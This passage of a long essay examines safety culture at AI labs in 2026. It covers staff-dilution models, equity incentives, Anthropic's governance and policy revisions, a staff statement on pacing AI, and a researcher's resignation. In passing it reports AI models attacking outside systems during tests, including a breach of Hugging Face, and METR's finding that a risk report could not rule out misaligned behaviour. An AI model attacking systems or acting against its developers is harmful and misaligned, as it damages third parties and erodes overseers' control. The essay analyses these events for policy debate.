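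The calculation assumes that managers fix every flaw their staff find. If A's managers ignore most warnings, its safety researchers achieve little there, so less is lost when they move. With these numbers, the move reduces the total number of unfixed flaws if A fixes fewer than about 57% of those it finds and B fixes all of them. A researcher deciding whether to leave could therefore reasonably start by asking how often managers have acted on the team's warnings.

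Concentrating safety researchers in one lab can also help if some work needs a large team. If a full set of tests takes 120 people, neither lab could run it before the move, but B can afterwards. B may then publish its methods for A to use, as Anthropic did with sparse autoencoders. A lab with a strong safety team can also show that careful testing is compatible with commercial success, which makes it harder for rivals to call it impractical.

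The danger of safety researchers leaving a lab is greatest when one careless lab could cause a disaster that affects everyone. If they move from lab A to lab B, more thorough testing at B doesn't make A's models safer, and A has lost people who might have objected to a reckless launch. Those who stay at A also have less influence over their colleagues. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on majority opinion and incentives. Someone who asks for another month of testing will find fewer allies when 6% of the staff work on safety than when 10% do.

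A can hire replacements, as OpenAI did when it recruited Scandinaro. The safety community would then supply both labs, and the total could rise. But if A fills the 40 posts from outside that community, its team may not have the same standards, even though it will be as large as before.

B's advantage could disappear too. If it doubled its staff to 2,080 without hiring or losing any safety researchers, their share would fall from about 13% to under 7%, close to the level at A.

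## Anthropic's growth from a founding group of safety researchers to a public company

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. The company had about 5,300 employees when it prepared to list its shares in November 2026, and at least 82% of them had joined since the end of 2024. Its staff now hold some of the most valuable shares in the industry. If outside hiring and share wealth weaken safety norms, the effect should be visible at Anthropic.

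### Headcount from 2021 to the listing

| Date | Staff | Largest share they could form of the 5,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding, 2021 | 7 co-founders and a few colleagues | well under 1% |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 2% |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 6% |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | 18% |
| February 2026 | about 2,500 | 47% |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | 100% |

The 2023 figures come from The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. The figures for the end of 2024 and September 2026 come from the company's share registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The February 2026 figure is a round number that Dario Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The last column assumes nobody left, so the true shares are lower.

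In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 800 in seven or eight months and had then slowed down, because he wanted to be more careful as it approached 1,000. But over the next 21 months the company grew 5.6-fold, or roughly 170% a year.

### Screening and inducting recruits

Anthropic could not have filled these jobs from the safety community. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide. If Anthropic had hired all of them, they would make up about a fifth of its staff. It also needed salespeople, lawyers and engineers who could keep a service running for millions of customers. Its senior hires included three people who had built their careers outside AI safety: Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, to run products; Krishna Rao, from the sports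 merchandise company Fanatics Commerce, to run finance; and Rahul Patil, from the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer.

Anthropic tries to select people who believe in its mission. On its application form, it asks people why they want to work there and tells them that the answer carries a lot of weight, and candidates describe a separate interview about values. But this screening gets harder as the job becomes more valuable. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants really care about AI risk, and interviewers pass 90% of these but only 30% of the others. Then 27 committed applicants and 21 others get through, so 56% of recruits are committed. Once applicants know what interviewers want to hear, perhaps 70% of the others pass the same interview. Then 49 of them get through, and only 36% of recruits are committed.

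The induction of new staff depends a good deal on Amodei. He told Patel that he spent a third or more of his time on the company's culture, and that every couple of weeks he spoke to the whole staff about what was on his mind, working from a document of three or four pages. Such a talk reaches 5,000 people as easily as 500, but it probably can't replace working beside someone who has delayed a launch over a bad test result, and there are now far fewer such people per recruit.

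There is a little evidence that the induction works. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 that its staff understood the risks well, whereas staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He was critical of both companies by then. However, he worked on model training, and his colleagues there may not be representative of staff in other departments, such as sales.

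### A model of dilution

A simple model shows how growth changes the share of staff who hold a norm. Let s be the committed share of staff this year, g the growth rate, q the share who leave in a year, and h the committed share of recruits. For every 100 staff, 100q leave and the company ends the year with 100(1 + g), so it must hire 100(g + q). If committed people leave as often as anyone else, next year's committed share is:

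[(1 − q)s + (g + q)h] / (1 + g)

In a hypothetical lab, 80% of staff are committed (s = 0.8), as are 30% of recruits (h = 0.3). Each year the lab doubles in size (g = 1) and loses 10% of its staff (q = 0.1). The committed share falls to 0.525 after one year and 0.40 after two, and it approaches 0.3, the share among recruits. The gap between s and h shrinks by 55% each year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the committed share at Anthropic or any other lab.

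The founders' beliefs eventually stop affecting the result of this calculation unless veterans persuade newcomers. If by the end of each year veterans have persuaded a fifth of the uncommitted staff, including that year's recruits, the committed share settles near 0.52.

| Assumptions | Long-run committed share |
|---|---|
| Nobody is persuaded | 0.30 |
| A fifth of the uncommitted come round each year | 0.52 |
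| The same, but growth of 170% a year | 0.49 |
| The same, but growth of 20% a year | 0.65 |
| The same, but half of recruits are committed | 0.66 |
| Two-fifths come round each year | 0.68 |

Growing at 170% rather than 100% makes little difference in the long run, because at either rate most staff are new. A lab that wants to keep its culture while growing this fast gets more from choosing recruits carefully or training them well than from growing slightly slower. It would have to slow to about 20% a year to get the same benefit, and no leading lab is likely to choose that.

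The committed share of staff can also fall while the number of committed people rises. In the version without persuasion, a lab that starts with 100 staff, 80 of them committed, has 400 staff two years later, about 160 of them committed. That lab could run twice as many careful tests, because it has twice as many committed people to run them. A petition's influence depends more on the share who sign, because managers will ask how many of their staff did not.

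J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a richer model in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). They simulated organisations in which each member has a score for how fully they have adopted the culture managers want. Managers hire more or less selectively, and colleagues and managers then pull each member's score up or down. New members are the most impressionable, and those who fit badly are more likely to leave. Harrison and Carroll ran the model with settings meant to resemble different kinds of organisation, from government bureaucracies to fast-growing young firms. The cultures generally settled at a stable level, and some withstood a lot of turnover and growth.

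Their result is more hopeful than the simple formula because it assumes that newcomers learn quickly and that people who fit poorly leave. The second assumption may not suit an AI lab, where the researcher who cares most about safety can be the one who fits worst and resigns. But such departures matter less during rapid growth than their publicity suggests. If committed staff left at 20% a year and everyone else at 10%, the formula's long-run share with no persuasion would fall only from 0.30 to 0.28. Losing the people who teach recruits would do more damage.

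Both models treat commitment as something each person has to some degree, and they count every member's beliefs about equally. The average can mislead at a company that a few people control. Anthropic could hire mostly engineers who are indifferent to safety and stay careful because its leaders insist on it, or it could keep a worried workforce and race anyway.

### What staff own and when they can sell it

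Anthropic has paid for its growth largely in shares. According to EconoTimes, its personnel expenses were $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times those of a year earlier. Share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million, so shares made up almost four-fifths of the combined increase.

Staff and other non-founders could sell only 10% of their combined holdings on the first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). This implies that the group held about 3.2 billion shares and rights to shares. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

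Until then their wealth depends on a volatile price. MarketWatch reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and ended the week near $88. An engineer's 50,000 locked shares would have fallen in value from about $5.6 million to $4.4 million.

### How shares could weaken commitment

Fear of loss is the simplest mechanism. At OpenAI before 2024, individual critics risked losing their own units. At a listed company, a careful decision can cost every shareholder money at once. If delaying a model by two months knocked 5% off Anthropic's share price, the engineer with $4.4 million would lose $220,000. A colleague with a similar grant would lose about as much, and so might be less willing to back a researcher's request for more testing than when the shares were worth little.

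Owning shares might also change what people believe. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested a similar effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of volunteers the same evidence from a real lawsuit over a traffic accident, and asked one to act for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. Plaintiffs thought a fair award was higher than defendants did. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

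If AI researchers are like these volunteers, it matters whether they thought hard about AI risk before or after they owned shares. Many of Anthropic's early staff had worried about it for years before the company existed. A recruit from a payments firm in 2026 may have received a share grant worth millions before reading any papers on alignment. The volunteers were students bargaining over small sums in a laboratory, so the comparison is distant, and no experiment of this kind has used AI staff.

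Senior staff at Anthropic have publicly expressed concern about the dangers of AI, even though senior people usually hold the most shares. Wealth has evidently not made them complacent, contrary to the crudest version of the theory, in which shareholders convince themselves that AI is harmless. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, as writing of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

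A more convenient belief is that the world is safer if Anthropic stays among the leading AI developers. Someone who holds it can take the risk fully seriously and still go to work, keep their shares and train the next model. The belief may also be true. The company's founders held it when their shares were worth very little, which is some evidence that money was not the source of the belief. But a great deal of money now depends on it, and staff have good reason to ask outsiders to check their reasoning.

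### How shares could strengthen it

Wealth also makes people harder to intimidate, because they can afford to lose their jobs. Some act before they have that security, as Coxon did when he gave up unvested shares by resigning, but most will find it easier once they have it. The same person may therefore be cautious in December 2026, when nearly all their shares are locked up, and outspoken the following summer.

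The danger is that newly rich employees will leave quietly. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared American companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Weaker firms may be more likely to withdraw, so the study used stock market swings just after filing, which affect whether a firm goes ahead but have little to do with its quality. Inventors at the firms that went public were about 18% more likely to leave, and the patents of those who stayed became less influential. Anthropic's longest-serving staff have the most vested shares and are the most likely to have joined for safety reasons. In the dilution model, their departure would lower both the share of staff committed to safety and the rate at which recruits become committed.

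Founders can also reduce their personal stake by giving shares away. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge Pollard values at $112 billion at the IPO price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's ordinary shares at about 240 million, worth almost $20 billion at $83 a share. The pledge is a sign of sincerity, but a founder who keeps it will still have about $4 billion, so it hardly removes the financial interest.

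Employees also have a strong incentive to give, because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares. Its job advertisements have offered one matching share for each share donated, on up to a quarter of an employee's equity grant. Suppose an engineer owns 40,000 vested shares worth $83 each and gives away 10,000. The charity receives 20,000 shares worth $1.66 million, and the engineer gives up $830,000 before any tax relief. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost of the match.

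Much of this money will go to global health and animal welfare, but some will reach the safety community. It could pay for research no company would fund, but it could also give organisations that ought to criticise Anthropic a reason to hope its shares do well. Pollard reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund AI safety through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), moved their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. This removes their personal conflict of interest, but a charity whose budget depends on Anthropic shares has a conflict of its own unless it sells them promptly.

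### The trust and the votes

Anthropic's founders also tried to protect its mission by law, so that it would not depend wholly on staff beliefs. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

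This protects directors who choose caution more than it requires them to. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who draws a comparison with Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. He says an ordinary company's directors could hardly refuse such a high offer, whereas those of a public benefit corporation could consider the harm a buyer might do. But the company has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

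The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to act as a check on the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect four of the seven directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. The share lasts as long as at least three founders remain in the group that holds it. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares without losing this voting power.

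Existing trustees choose new ones, so the trust can preserve a founding belief as long as they pick people who share it. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, who left in 2024 to join the US government. The four trustees at the time of the listing were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government. They are distinguished people with little reason to defer to Amodei, but none of them is known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body, which seems right. Its members could tell whether managers were hiding something, but they would need help to judge whether a test for deception was any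 good.

Outsiders also can't tell how secure the trust is. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the pre-IPO charter that would let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Because employees hold special shares, dilution affects votes as well as culture. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving staff a tie-breaking vote on some corporate matters. If founders and staff combined to overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz thinks they could, most of the staff voting would be people who joined in 2025 or later. Whether they voted to protect the mission or the share price may depend on whom Anthropic has been hiring.

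### Revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's actions are better evidence than any of these structures. The central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025).

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an Anthropic employee who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains how the promise was supposed to create urgency. If a company's policy forbids training a model with a certain ability until certain protections are in place, the company will hurry to build them. But the company can also change the policy, and in May 2025 Anthropic did some of both. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. On 14 May,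 version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards. Insiders are a serious threat at a company hiring thousands of new people, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees with access to systems that handle a model's weights.

The larger change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some reports. The strict rule about holding back until safeguards are ready became mainly a recommendation for the industry. An appendix deals with competitors, and TIME reported that Anthropic would consider delaying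 a model if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either. Newer models came out before longer laboratory studies could finish. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. Some safeguards it had planned for later models, such as security against the most capable states, were probably beyond what any one company could achieve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while rivals pressed ahead.

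GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research institute, accepts much of this. It argues that a company should be honest about its limits rather than retain commitments it won't follow. It describes the new reports as valuable, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that without firm thresholds, the danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

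The critics have the stronger argument about the purpose of the original promise. It was clear in 2023 that rivals might press ahead, and a promise that lapses when they do offers little protection in a race. Anthropic may still be right that stopping alone would have achieved nothing. On the four-step scale, the original norm reached the second step and failed at the third, when keeping it put the company's place among the leading developers at risk.

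Dilution by new hires does not explain this failure well, because the people who made the change included founders and someone who had helped invent the policy. Hiring engineers from payments firms did not force it on them. They said they were responding to competition, which puts pressure on staff whether or not they are committed to safety. Their shares in the company may have made the argument easier to accept, but outsiders cannot tell.

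On the day version 3.0 took effect, Pete Hegseth met Amodei to demand the Pentagon terms that Amodei refused two days later. That week, Anthropic loosened a limit on how it builds its models but kept one on how a customer could use them. A company that was simply losing its principles as it grew would probably have given up both limits.

Smaller revisions followed, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Both kept the same structure. The company has still sometimes accepted delay. Beatrice Nolan reported that it took steps to pause training while it investigated incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems during tests, though she noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly developing more powerful models at the time. Mowshowitz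 reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down what the company would sacrifice for safety and treating a slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together.

### METR's review of the risk report

The new policy has at least let outsiders check the company's reasoning. In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that dealt with models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such behavior was low as of July. METR thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

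This finding is uncomfortable for a lab that has recruited so many of the field's safety researchers. It does not show that they have stopped caring, since nobody else knows how to rule out misalignment either. But if safety at Anthropic depends mainly on what its models cannot yet do, then even with sincere staff it will weaken as the models improve.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and because of them it rated the company's monitoring lower than it would have from the published evidence alone. The public report would therefore have given readers too favourable an impression. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the examples, but it did so under a voluntary policy that it can revise again.

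## The 2026 staff statement on pacing AI and Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its leaders blamed competition. Its chief executive and more than 500 of its staff later joined employees of rival labs in asking for a way to slow all the competitors at once. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

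### Who signed

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list that evening, when it had 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 the next day and had passed 1,300 by September, according to Nolan.

At least five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed the statement, including Dario Amodei. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. Recruiters and account executives signed as well, so some concern about the pace of AI extends beyond the research teams. Sofia Liguori signed some months before she resigned from Google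 DeepMind over its military contracts.

Anthropic's 533 signatories were about 10% of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September, and a somewhat larger share of its staff in July. That is twice the share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter, but far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who demanded Sam Altman's return.

Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names. No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter by name, but most of OpenAI's signatories in 2026 gave their names. The company's chief scientist had already signed, which probably made it easier for them. Those who stayed anonymous may have feared hostile attention from outside their companies, or expected managers to change their minds.

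### Why they asked the government

The signatories were trying to solve a problem that no single employer can solve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model for it, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, but a lab that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slow down than that both race.

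The game can also include an inspector who fines labs 5 for racing but catches only some offenders. A lab that expects its rival to slow down gains 1 by racing, so it will slow down too if the inspector catches more than 20% of offenders. A lab that expects its rival to race will slow down only if the inspector catches more than 40%. An agreement to slow down therefore depends on an inspector being able to detect cheating, and on each lab trusting that the others also believe the inspector can.

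Antitrust law is another obstacle. Benton, the researcher who left Anthropic's safety team for METR that August, points out that companies would currently risk liability if they agreed among themselves to hold back. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would still like labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

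In most of the earlier cases, staff wanted something their employer could grant or refuse. This time managers and staff wanted the same thing from somebody else, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore poor evidence of how much leverage staff have over managers, but better evidence of what people at several levels of the labs are prepared to say together.

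### Wide agreement or a cheap demand

In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026) that he found the agreement striking because the companies have so many bitter rivalries. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause", but they wanted to be able to have one later.

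The signatories also disagreed with one another, and the statement they signed leaves most of the hard decisions open. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes some of the comments they posted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, went further and wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

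An earlier statement gives some idea of how much the mild wording helped. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted the lab employees who had signed.

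| Lab | Signed the 2025 call for a prohibition | Signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 (DeepMind) | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

Events explain part of the difference. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and a week before the July statement OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Some people who refused to sign in 2025 had probably changed their minds. But none of the leaders of the four labs had signed the first statement, and several had been worried about these risks for years. For them, the more likely explanation is that signing the July statement had fewer downsides.

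The companies' lobbying also doesn't match what they endorsed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, noted that OpenAI had tried to water down or block bills in Massachusetts and elsewhere that would make labs submit to outside audits. Any system for pacing AI would need outsiders who can check what a lab is training. A company might have good objections to a particular audit bill, but one that keeps opposing audits cannot strongly support international inspection.

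Both readings are partly right. The signatures are good evidence that many people near the top of the labs think the danger is real and would accept limits that applied to everyone. They provide very little evidence of what those people would give up without such limits.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of Anthropic's 533 signatories, announced on X six weeks later, on 8 September, that he was leaving the industry. The 27-year-old British researcher worked on pretraining. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, looking for a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

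Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The second problem is probably harder to fix, because a company can teach its staff about a danger they have overlooked, but Anthropic's staff already knew about it and had an argument for carrying on.

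Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which he said helped people justify pressing ahead. His account is based on four months at the company and concerns its future more than its record. In an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

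Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, so Coxon lost his whole grant by leaving after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, some complained that people discover moral objections once their shares have vested. That complaint didn't apply to Coxon's Anthropic shares. He did keep his OpenAI shares, and after three years in the industry he could presumably afford losing the Anthropic grant better than most recent recruits could. But he was attacking OpenAI as well, so his shares there gave him a reason to keep quiet. Before May 2024, OpenAI could have threatened to take them away.

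Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened the public without saying what anyone should do. The criticism is partly fair, because Coxon's posts were mostly a warning, but he had signed a statement in July that proposed something fairly specific. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI of this kind.

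### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, added in a personal capacity that nobody could yet align these systems reliably and that the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

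Both men agreed with Coxon about the danger and the lack of a solution, but neither endorsed everything he had said. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was acting irresponsibly. His estimate is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

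The replies from Coxon's colleagues made the resignation much harder to dismiss. A company can call someone who leaves after four months poorly informed, but it can hardly say that about the person in charge of the problem. Hirschman treated exit and voice mostly as alternatives, but here they worked together. Coxon's resignation drew attention, and colleagues who knew more and had more to lose confirmed the main facts. If Hubinger had resigned too, readers would have had the accounts of two former employees and nobody inside the company to confirm them.

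### The argument over leaving

Coxon urged other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety work inside the labs was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes gave way to the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had spent years playing down the risks of his own research because he wanted to keep doing it, and suggested that lab staff might be making the same mistake.

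He also conceded that there were "real reasons to continue", above all that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public. He said he was not judging those who stayed. His letter was partly a recruiting notice for LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to build AI that people can control. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero gives people who leave the labs another place to work, although it can't employ everyone who might answer him.

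Access to information is the best argument for staying, and it is strongest for safety staff. Benton warns that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He concluded that he should help build outside checks, but those checks rely on insiders who will answer questions honestly. METR needed a contact at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that contact later lost his job. If every such insider had already followed Bengio's advice, METR would have had to deal with someone who cared less about the answers.

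Staff who stay may also influence decisions, as Saachi Jain did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in August, doubts that this influence extends to the most important decisions. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he believes the company was founded sincerely and selects altruistic people. But anyone who thinks Anthropic will do more good than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and he saw how hard it was to win support for any decision that risked its falling behind. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable.

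Each of those steps could have been reasonable when Anthropic took it, since its rivals were advancing too. Zarkesh argues that the same reasoning would have justified any of them. He says his doubts grew stronger during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Someone who had just quit over such doubts might have found them confirmed in any conversation, but he is right that people who never leave seldom hear outsiders test the company's reasoning.

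Whether a safety researcher should resign also depends on who would replace her. Benton says many safety researchers feel that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take over, and the same worry applies to individual jobs. Suppose a researcher would find ten serious flaws in a year, her likely replacement would find six, and managers would fix half of the flaws either one reported. By staying, she would get two more flaws fixed each year. If managers fixed only a tenth, she would get just 0.4 more fixed, and she would do more good at an outside evaluator if her work there led labs to fix even one extra flaw a year.

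The calculation is reversed for a pretraining researcher like Coxon. The better he is than his replacement, the more he speeds up the development he fears. If he is no better, his staying does neither harm nor good, so "someone else would do it" can excuse him for keeping the job but doesn't give him a public-spirited reason to want it. He could still argue that he does good by influencing colleagues or giving money away.

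Few people inside the labs have put their names to a long defense of staying. Hubinger comes closest. Others have defended it through their career choices. Jan Leike quit OpenAI over its priorities and went to another lab, and Joe Carlsmith left a major funder of safety work to join Anthropic. Coxon gave TIME a less flattering explanation of why people stay, in a passage that Bengio quotes. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening, put their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

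Bengio's advice is sound for capability researchers who share his fears and for safety staff whose managers ignore them. It is probably wrong for safety staff who can still delay a launch or who are willing to speak as frankly as Hubinger and Marks did. Hirschman's warning about public schools applies to them, since a lab that loses its most demanding employees will hear fewer objections. Few people seem to have taken the advice. Seven weeks after Bengio's letter, Zarkesh wrote that not many people leave Anthropic.

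### What the labs did by December

The summer's security incidents explain the labs' first pauses better than staff pressure does. Axios reported on 30 July, two days after the staff statement appeared, that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also deactivated the research prototype involved. Anthropic announced its own incidents about a week after OpenAI's, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to PBS. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause AI development, so its staff were not pushing a reluctant company when they signed the statement.

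Nolan attributes later pauses in training partly to growing concern among employees. That is plausible, because managers who had signed the statement would have found it awkward to carry on as before. But the pauses were partial. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

Coxon's resignation did not stop either company from developing stronger models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three weeks later, but it cited failed alignment tests and released a successor in November. Anthropic completed its share listing that month. On the four-step scale, the norm that labs should be ready to slow down together has passed the first step. It has arguably reached the second, since two labs endorsed the statement in writing, though without committing to anything. No lab has yet had to follow the norm at a loss.

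Staff may be starting to ask more of their employers. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) recounts a late November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. Some of the debate was about keeping future models for internal use, and some about whether to train them at all. Keeping a model internal would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

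### What governments did, and why this resignation mattered

Before the staff statement, the US government had already shown it could hold back individual labs. It had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions were about national security and did not give rival labs a shared rule to follow.

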